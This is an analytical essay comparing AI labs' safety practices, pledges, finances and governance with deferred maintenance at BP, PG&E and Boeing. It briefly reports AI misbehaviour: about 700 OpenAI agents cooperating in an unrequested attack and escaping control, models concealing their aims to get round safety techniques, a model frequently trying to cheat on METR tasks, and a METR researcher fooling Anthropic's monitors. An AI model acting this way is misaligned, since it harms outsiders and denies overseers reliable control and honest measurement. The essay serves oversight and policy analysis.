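In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, which in practice comes from large numbers of specialised chips.

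Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received close to 20% and that executives had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*) later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, mostly on its oldest chips. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, but the company disputes this.

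The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The 20% referred to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the new total. The New Yorker's figure alone therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the promise, but Kahn's sources used the July 2023 amount for their comparison and still found a large shortfall.

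OpenAI has since described the promise more broadly. After five US senators asked about it in 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the 20% was for safety work "across the entire company", NDTV reported. The original announcement expected many teams to contribute, but it reserved the computing power for controlling superintelligent systems and described the safety of existing products as separate work. Altman's version is easier to fulfil. The four-year period runs until July 2027.

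### Security work after the attack

Before July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses of its models that it considered most dangerous, so it did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or access the internet, then checked each use before allowing it again. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and postponed its largest planned run of that kind. This caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

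The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not reveal what share of its computing it monitors. If the share were one tenth, monitoring would use computing power equal to about 2% of the total, and if it were half, about 10%. Before the attack, OpenAI had been saving the money that this computing power costs.

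OpenAI accepted these delays without a regulator ordering them, so commercial pressure does not always prevent a lab from slowing down. But it acted after an accident and after finding early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

### Late documents and reinterpreted safeguards

Labs publish safety frameworks that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on the older model, and later said that Google had also run extra tests and found the update safe to release. Google released Gemini 3.1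 Pro seven days after the update, with separate documentation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If so, the documents were only a week late, but users could not have known that anything was missing.

Gallagher describes two cases in which labs decided that a safeguard did not apply:

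- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the rule only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
- The AI lab xAI said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code.

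### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

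Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a subtler reason. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not dangerous, because a finding of danger could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. His argument deserves some weight, since a rule can distort safety measurements if an honest result would badly harm the company. But his account also means that someone close to the policy saw commercial pressure affecting safety decisions. That is more direct evidence of such pressure than anyone has published about OpenAI's July attack.

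PG&E made a similar change when it stopped requiring crews to climb its towers at regular intervals. Once a company drops a rule, the work it required is no longer officially overdue. Anthropic was much more open than PG&E because it explained its change and promised to publish reports every three to six months. These reports would cover its models' risks, including gaps between its own precautions and those it recommends for the whole industry.

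The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks and that many of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the grades, which ranged from C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for three companies. It matters less for the finding about pledges, because readers can compare the old policies with the new ones.

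### Where the comparison holds

A lab that delays safety work benefits immediately, as BP did when it postponed repairs. Cutting three weeks of testing can let the lab start sales three weeks earlier, and it can use any chips it withholds from the safety team for other work the same day.

Customers cannot see the backlog. A chatbot that testers examined for three days answers questions as fluently as one they examined for a month. Electricity from the Caribou-Palermo line also seemed normal to PG&E's customers until the hook broke.

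A run of releases without an accident is also weak evidence of safety. If each release had a 1 in 20 chance of causing serious harm, a lab would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without any (0.95¹⁰). Good test results can mislead too. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that a model it had built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that its existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI said it suspended access to the model and used what it had learned to design new tests.

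### Where it breaks down

PG&E had set written limits for wear on steel parts. Anyone who climbed the tower could have measured the hook against them, and a new hook would have solved the problem.

AI labs have no comparable measure of danger. When METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this does not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

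Some safety problems also have no known repair. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no way to control a superintelligent system, so the Superalignment team could have received its full 20% and still failed. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A lab can defer the search for a solution to such problems, but it can hardly defer a repair that nobody knows how to make. Other safeguards are well understood, and OpenAI knew how to isolate its tests better and monitor more of them. Deferred maintenance therefore describes its security work much better than its research.

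Labs also replace their models quickly. The broken hook may have hung on its tower for 97 years, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. A test lasting 20 business days would have taken more than a third of that time. When a lab retires a model, faults specific to that model stop mattering, but the lab has to start testing again on the next one. A good safety record is also less informative than it would be for a pipe, because it comes from earlier, less capable models.

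Finally, PG&E could not stop the hooks on its towers from becoming more dangerous with age, but the danger from AI models grows mainly when a lab trains or releases a more capable one. A lab whose safety work has fallen behind can therefore stop the backlog from growing by delaying its next model. Four labs pledged to delay models in that situation but later weakened their pledges.

### How a gap can grow without a budget cut

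Because the safety work a lab needs to do grows with capability, the lab can fall behind even while spending more on safety every year. Suppose a lab starts with exactly enough testing capacity, but the testing it needs doubles every six months while its capacity grows by 50% a year. After one year, it can do less than 40% of the testing it needs.

| Time | Testing needed | Testing capacity | Share covered |
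|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.50 | 38% |
| 18 months | 8 | 1.84 | 23% |
| 2 years | 16 | 2.25 | 14% |

The need for testing quadruples each year while capacity grows by 50%, so the share covered after *t* years is (1.5 ÷ 4)ᵗ, or 0.375ᵗ. After two years the lab can do only about 14% of the testing it needs, even though its capacity has more than doubled. An investigator would find no decision like BP's 25% cut, because nobody has cut a budget.

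These growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the need doubled only once a year, the lab would cover 56% of it after two years. Automation might also increase capacity much faster than 50% a year. A lab that did the most important tests first could detect most of the danger with 14% of the needed work.

Testing capacity can shrink when a model becomes too good for the existing tests. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations". Those tests could no longer help rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, so Anthropic needed new ones just to know as much about this model as it had known about earlier ones.

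### Technical debt

Technical debt is the software version of deferred maintenance. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in 1992. A team takes a shortcut to finish sooner, and the untidy code then slows every later change, like interest on a loan. If a shortcut saves ten days but adds half a day to each later change, the saving is gone after 20 changes.

This describes OpenAI's research systems well. They contained shared services and standing permissions that attackers could exploit. After the attack, OpenAI had to remove or restrict many of these while its researchers waited, and a significant number of projects using Astra were still on hold in mid-August. The shortcuts had become more dangerous because more capable agents were using the same systems, not because the software had worn out. Replacing one model with the next would not have removed the shortcuts.

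Technical debt is a less useful comparison for missing tests. Programmers notice bad code and complain about it because it regularly slows them down. Skipping a safety test slows nobody down, so a lab may have no reminder that the test is missing until something goes wrong.

### Measuring the backlog

A lab could make much of its backlog visible by publishing a few figures regularly:

- the days and level of access that each tester had, and any planned tests that remained unfinished at release
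- the computing power that safety teams requested and received, as a share of a clearly defined total
- the share of its models' tool use that it monitors
- the number of known security weaknesses awaiting repair, and how long each has waited
- the due date of each promised document or safeguard, and the reason for any change

The security figures would be most like an ordinary maintenance record, because staff can usually tell when they have fixed a weakness. The number of testing days would be easier to manipulate, because a lab could allow 20 days but only let testers send the model questions. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose describing access in three levels. At the highest level, testers can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to see what it can do.

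None of these figures would reveal a danger that nobody had thought to look for. A broader inspection might, and METR carried one out in early 2026, using non-public information and the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that reviewing a whole company at intervals is more promising than examining one model at its release. As part of this work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes used to develop the attacks.

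## How AI labs resemble these companies and how they differ

The industrial cases are a useful guide to AI labs only to the extent that the labs work like BP, PG&E and Boeing. The table compares the labs with these companies on ten features. Anthropic and OpenAI differ considerably in their finances and in who controls them, so some of the verdicts fit one lab better than the other.

| Feature | BP, PG&E and Boeing | AI labs | Verdict |
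|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Budget and profit targets at prosperous companies | Need for fast growth, in OpenAI's case despite large losses | Partial match |
| Fixed obligations | Played little part in the decisions before the accidents | About $900 billion at Anthropic, mostly for computing | Mismatch |
| Rivalry | Fierce for Boeing, slight for PG&E's power lines | Fierce, and customers can leave quickly | Match with Boeing |
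| Who bears the harm | Workers, residents and passengers | Mostly outsiders, and in the worst case everyone | Partial match |
| Insurance | PG&E's wildfire liabilities led to bankruptcy | Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Match with PG&E |
| Owners' control | Ordinary shareholders elected the directors | Founders, a trust or a foundation elect them | Mismatch |
| Share-based pay | Mostly for senior people, alongside bonuses for low costs | Ordinary staff own shares too | Partial match |
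| Staff who can object | Warned managers privately, with little effect | Often speak publicly and are hard to replace | Partial match |
| Safety regulation | Detailed rules, weakly enforced | Labs mostly write their own tests and limits | Partial match |
| Knowledge of how failures happen | Good for worn metal and overfilled towers | Poor | Mismatch |

### Cash and compute commitments

BP, PG&E and Boeing were making good profits when they cut or limited safety work. AI labs are under pressure to grow, and not all of them make money. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned and depends on investors to cover the difference.

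Anthropic is in a much stronger financial position. It went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from a private sale to seven technology companies (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that it already had about $131 billion on hand. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

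Anthropic has also signed multi-year contracts that commit it to paying for computing capacity. These commitments rose from roughly $800 billion in its October filing to $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't need it.

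Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have made far smaller commitments to Anthropic. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Anthropic's cash makes it easier to delay a model for safety work, while its commitments make it harder. With the proceeds of the share sale, Anthropic has about $248 billion. If it delayed a model for three months and lost $10 billion in sales, the loss would be about 4% of that sum, so it could afford to wait. But BP could have afforded a flare just as easily and did not install one, so having the money does not show that Anthropic will wait when it should.

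The commitments matter more over several years. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, it would take in $288 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030 and owe $452 billion, mostly for computing. Its cash could cover the gap of about $163 billion, but only about $20 billion a year would be left for salaries and everything else, and the company would still owe almost $450 billion after 2030.

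Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model, but not to stop growing for long. An investigator who examined a single release might find that the company could have moved every deadline. The financial pressure would be visible across the whole series of releases, because customers are unlikely to spend much more each year unless the models keep improving.

The contracts could help safety teams when a lab has idle chips, because it has to pay for them anyway and can run safety tests on them at almost no extra cost. But Anthropic had no spare chips in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion on extra capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. When chips are that scarce, safety work takes chips that the lab could otherwise use to serve customers or train its next model.

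High fixed costs seem to have done no harm at the nuclear plants that Hausman studied, because owners who neglected maintenance soon lost money from shutdowns. A lab has the same reason to keep its service running, but less reason to look for dangers that don't interrupt it.

### Competition

Anthropic's customers can switch to a rival much faster than American Airlines could switch to Airbus, because they don't have to wait for aircraft or retrain pilots. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to several Anthropic models that users disliked and to OpenAI's Astra, which impressed them.

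Mowshowitz also interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Boeing's managers reasoned similarly about Airbus. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds another source of pressure, the rivalry between the United States and China, which gives governments a reason to want speed as well. NASA is a closer parallel for that kind of pressure than any of the three companies.

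### Who gets hurt and who pays

The people who died at Texas City, in Paradise and on the two Boeing aircraft had no say in the decisions that put them at risk. When OpenAI's agents got out of control in July 2026, they also harmed outsiders, though far less seriously. Anthropic warns of much greater harm in its S-1 filing, which says AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

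A global catastrophe caused by AI would also harm the people who run the labs, whereas BP executives in London were in no danger from the blowdown drum. This ought to make the labs more careful, but the effect may be small because each lab keeps the revenue from its own models while everyone shares the danger. A manager who expects a rival to build the same thing anyway may also see little point in holding back.

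Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. A lab may therefore have no insurer with enough at stake to check its precautions against the worst risks.

PG&E is the closest parallel. Its wildfire liabilities drove it into bankruptcy, and it paid victims partly in its own shares. Anthropic could pay a much larger judgment than most companies. But it has promised its suppliers several times as much money as it has, so if a disaster were large enough to bankrupt it, victims might have to compete with those suppliers for its remaining assets.

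### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Ordinary shareholders elected the directors of BP, PG&E and Boeing. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations, which have broader duties. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty gives directors a good legal answer to a shareholder who complains that safety work costs too much. But it does not specify how much weight they must give safety, so directors who favoured profit could also say they had struck a balance.

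Anthropic's other protection is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the trustees as experts in AI and ethics.

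Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the other three directors through their company, which holds one special share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. The shares that the public can buy carry the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares have no general vote. Outside shareholders therefore cannot elect or remove any director, even if they all agree. Before the share sale, investors had elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

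Critics have long asked whether shareholders could abolish the trust. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule it and that Anthropic had never shown otherwise. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper with a similar conclusion, that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The blogger known as loops found no power to do this in the company's charter as it stood before the share sale, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

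The October filing shifted this power toward the company's founders and employees. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the two groups together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of share with votes on limited matters. The arrangement therefore protects the trust well from outside shareholders but less well from insiders, many of whom also own ordinary shares.

It is also unclear what the trust would do in a dispute about safety. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust's choices of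 director give this view some support, since they include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's commercial company has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper, this is a clearer power to stop a release than any found in Anthropic's filings.

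The foundation would have to choose to use its power. Unless the safety committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, observes the commercial board without a vote.

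OpenAI's board has tested its authority once, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode shows that directors with a clear legal right to act may be unable to uphold their decision when staff and investors oppose them. It does not show that financial interests overrode caution, because an independent review found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety.

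OpenAI's foundation is stronger now because it has an agreement with a state attorney general. But a company that loses more than $10 billion in a quarter cannot ignore its investors. A critic whom Fortune interviewed expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Whether founders' control removes the pressure

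Founders who cannot lose a vote can ignore a shareholder who wants quicker profits. That protection would have made little difference in the industrial cases. The budget cuts at Texas City began with executives' targets, and Boeing's managers opposed simulator training because of a promise to a customer, so neither decision involved a shareholder vote.

Most of the other sources of pressure remain at Anthropic. Five of the seven companies in the private share sale already sell it chips or computing capacity. Some suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that nobody has shown a supplier using these rights to pressure the company. Still, a supplier may have more influence through such a contract than through a small block of votes, much as a bank gains influence over a firm that breaks a loan covenant.

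The founders may also want growth for their own reasons, such as wealth, influence over how AI develops, or a belief that a less careful rival would otherwise win. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their special share with those that keep other founders in charge. Zuckerberg's control of Meta did not protect it from commercial pressure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, reports that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". It also cites a former employee's testimony that the company ignored its own research on the harm Instagram did to teenage girls.

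Founders' control therefore removes pressure from outside shareholders, but it leaves much to the judgment of seven people. If they care about safety as much as they say, they can accept a loss that most boards could not defend. But outside shareholders who notice that the founders are wrong about a danger cannot outvote them.

### Staff who own shares

Dina reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Most of their holdings still depended on the share price. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in shares, sells a tenth, and then raises an objection that delays a model. If the delay cuts the share price by 10%, the researcher loses $900,000.

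Shares are a less precise incentive than the one PG&E gave its supervisors, who could earn more by spending less on inspections. A share price reflects all of a company's known conduct, including scandals, but investors cannot account for dangers they do not know about. Shares, like bonuses for low costs, therefore reward safety only when it is visible.

The finding that stock options for ordinary employees reduce injuries may not apply to AI labs, because a model puts researchers in little more danger than anyone else. Wealth could also make staff more independent, since someone who has already sold $1 million of shares can afford to resign in protest, as few operators at Texas City could have.

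### Employees' doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both labs have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the labs can fix the problem, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether the labs should keep future models for their own use.

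Neither company dismissed these concerns. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

The closest industrial parallel to the AI employees' concerns is the Telos survey at Texas City, in which workers described an exceptional fear of catastrophe two months before the explosion. The survey is better evidence of what staff thought because the consultants questioned 1,080 people, while "many employees" at the AI labs could mean dozens or thousands. But the survey was about the refinery in general, whereas the AI staff are worried about particular models. The AI companies also received the warning before release, when it is easiest to act on.

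AI staff have more power than refinery workers did. They are hard to replace, rivals want to hire them and journalists report what they say. Barkett and colleagues cite public accounts by researchers who left the labs, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. Several accounts describe standards slipping as one release after another went well. But staff do not always use this power to push for caution. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used it to bring back the chief executive.

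### Who writes the rules

BP, PG&E and Boeing all had regulators with detailed safety rules, but these regulators seldom inspected, let the company spend its money as it chose, or handed much of the checking to the company itself. Barkett and colleagues compare the labs' position to delegated certification at Boeing, because the labs design, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them. They think the gap in expertise between the labs and outsiders is widening, because people learn to evaluate advanced models mainly by building them, which happens inside the labs.

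The comparison makes the labs look somewhat more constrained than they are. Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX against federal rules that Boeing could not rewrite, and the FAA could ground the aircraft. A lab can usually change its own safety limits, and several have, although governments and outside assessors have begun to play a larger role in oversight.

### How well anyone understands the danger

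Engineers understood the physical failures in the industrial cases well, at least afterwards. By contrast, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The same models write a growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a flawed model could damage the work meant to detect the flaw.

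Anthropic said in its amended filing of 2 November that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its safety policy, AI counts as having dramatically accelerated progress.

Barkett and colleagues accept that the analogy is weaker because engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. They argue that this difference makes matters worse, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. That is a reasonable ground for worry, but if people cannot tell a warning from normal behaviour, it is also harder to show that a lab is ignoring warnings.

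Kroll and colleagues disagree that AI is especially unusual. In their view, surprising behaviour is common in complicated software, and safety engineers have long dealt with systems that fail even when every part works as intended. They reject the idea of a disaster that comes from AI itself, and look for danger in how models, people, incentives and institutions interact. The July attack partly supports both views. Poor isolation and missed alerts are familiar system failures, but about 700 agents also cooperated in an attack that nobody had asked for, which industrial parts such as valves and hooks cannot do.

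### The case that the labs are drifting

The comparison between AI labs and Boeing is not new. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) argued that AI executives probably mean what they say about safety but will be tempted to take shortcuts as launch dates approach. Barkett and colleagues turn this into a more detailed argument. They take four processes from studies of the Challenger accident, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the 737 MAX crashes, and look for each of them at AI labs:

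- Under production pressure, the people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous, when the people who want to go ahead ought to prove that it is safe.
- Each model that a lab releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.
- Safety teams, product teams and executives know different things, so a concern may never reach the person who decides.
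- Independent oversight weakens, because the labs have the most expertise and the most influence over the standards.

OpenAI's missed warnings fit the third process well. The claim that AI labs combine processes which appeared singly in the earlier disasters is overstated, because Boeing combined all four. It had a rival to beat, a long record of successful 737s, a chief project engineer who did not know about the dangerous features of MCAS, and responsibility for most of its own certification. Any added danger from combining the four processes was therefore present at Boeing too.

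Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider range of failures. The submarine USS Scorpion sank after the US Navy shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner. After a stress test showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt Silicon Valley Bank, its risk staff changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. That case illustrates Karnofsky's worry about Anthropic's old promise to pause: people may adjust a measurement when an honest result would be too expensive.

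Their evidence about AI labs is thinner. They list symptoms such as races to release products and safety reviewers without a veto, but document few of them at particular labs. OpenAI's safety committee does have a veto, at least formally.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose accidents with unusually full records, which show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. They also concede that changes to safety policies and departures of researchers might mean that labs are learning. If so, they suggest, policies should change after new safety findings, whereas drift would lead labs to change them after competitive events. By this test, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is ambiguous, because the company cited both the weakness of its tests and the behaviour of its competitors.

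### Open warnings and safety as a selling point

AI labs talk about the dangers of their products far more openly than the industrial companies did. Transocean told its shareholders that the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion had been its best ever for safety, while Anthropic described risks in about 94 pages of its filing. Labs also employ substantial safety teams, and researchers had named many possible failures before any of them happened.

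A prospectus is partly a legal defence, since investors have a weaker claim over a risk that the company disclosed. Mowshowitz, who has read many such statements from Anthropic, thought the filing understated both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. BP had plenty of warnings too, but they stayed inside the company, so its executives could put off acting on them without outsiders noticing. Public warnings make it easier to hold a lab to account but do not by themselves change what it does.

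Another reply is that safety helps labs win customers. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts or code wants one that will not leak or destroy them, so a lab with a reputation for care may earn more. If so, commercial pressure could favour safety, as it may have done at the nuclear plants. However, airlines also wanted safe aircraft, and Boeing still sold thousands of 737 MAXs before anyone outside the company understood MCAS. Customers reward safety they can observe, such as an agent not deleting files, but they have little way of judging how a lab isolates its most dangerous tests.

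Better evidence comes from decisions that cost a lab money. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept to its position, although the dispute still threatens its sales. However, refusing certain uses is easier to defend in public than delaying for more testing. The research group Epoch AI reported that in April Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. That decision does not fit the simple view that labs always put revenue first.

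## Reforms after the failures and their counterparts in AI

After the industrial accidents, regulators, lawmakers and courts tried several ways to protect safety work, and later accidents roughly test some of them. OSHA has not adopted the proposal that dealt most directly with financial pressure. After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA to make companies review the effect on safety before they cut budgets, reduced staff or merged. The Board thought such reviews would have made the explosion less likely. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) lists 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations from the accident as successfully closed. This one was still open, and the Board rated OSHA's response unacceptable.

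The AI laws of California and the European Union do not require such a review either, so a lab that moves chips from safety testing to a new product does not have to work out which tests it is giving up.

### Measuring the neglected risk

BP's executives had judged safety at Texas City by its injury rate, so the CSB asked the oil industry to agree on indicators of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of indicators in April 2010. The upper two count fires and leaks and are suitable for public reporting, while the lower two track near misses and lapses within a plant, such as overdue inspections. BP's board also appointed directors to oversee process safety and began to track similar indicators.

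That same month, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling BP's Macondo well, which was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have shown this. A presidential commission found that many of the companies' riskier decisions had saved time and money. For example, BP sent home a team that could have checked the cement. But the commission's chief counsel said he had found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety.

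CSB investigators found that BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had paid too much attention to injury rates, the same weakness found at Texas City. On the day of the explosion, executives from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to praise its seven years without a lost-time injury. The accident is not a test of the new indicators, which were for refineries and petrochemical plants and had only just appeared. But it shows that BP had not applied the lesson of Texas City throughout the company five years later.

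Some evidence suggests that refinery safety has improved. Another standard written after Texas City keeps lightweight trailers out of hazardous areas. When a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded in 2018, its owner had already moved contractors' trailers off the site, and nobody died. An operator who had been in a thick-walled control room told the CSB that the money spent on it was "worth it". But in 2022 a vessel at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, overflowed with liquid, the same kind of failure that began the Texas City accident, and the resulting fire killed two workers.

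AI labs have no shared indicators of this kind. They do not agree on what to count, which may be why OpenAI had publicly disclosed far fewer losses of control than California counted. An AI version of the oil industry's tiers could require labs to publish every escape from a test environment and to track internally lesser lapses, such as unmonitored tests.

### Minimums that a budget cannot change

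Two airline accidents led to rules that left managers much less room to cut costs. In 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner killed 110 people in Florida. The FAA had earlier rejected a proposal to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in such holds because it thought the cost exceeded the benefit. In 1998 it required both and gave airlines three years to install them.

In 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California, killing 88 people, after the threads wore away in the jackscrew mechanism that moves the horizontal stabiliser. The airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications to about 2,550 flight hours, and the FAA had accepted the change. After the crash, the FAA ordered lubrication every 650 hours on aircraft of that type and a wear check every 2,000.

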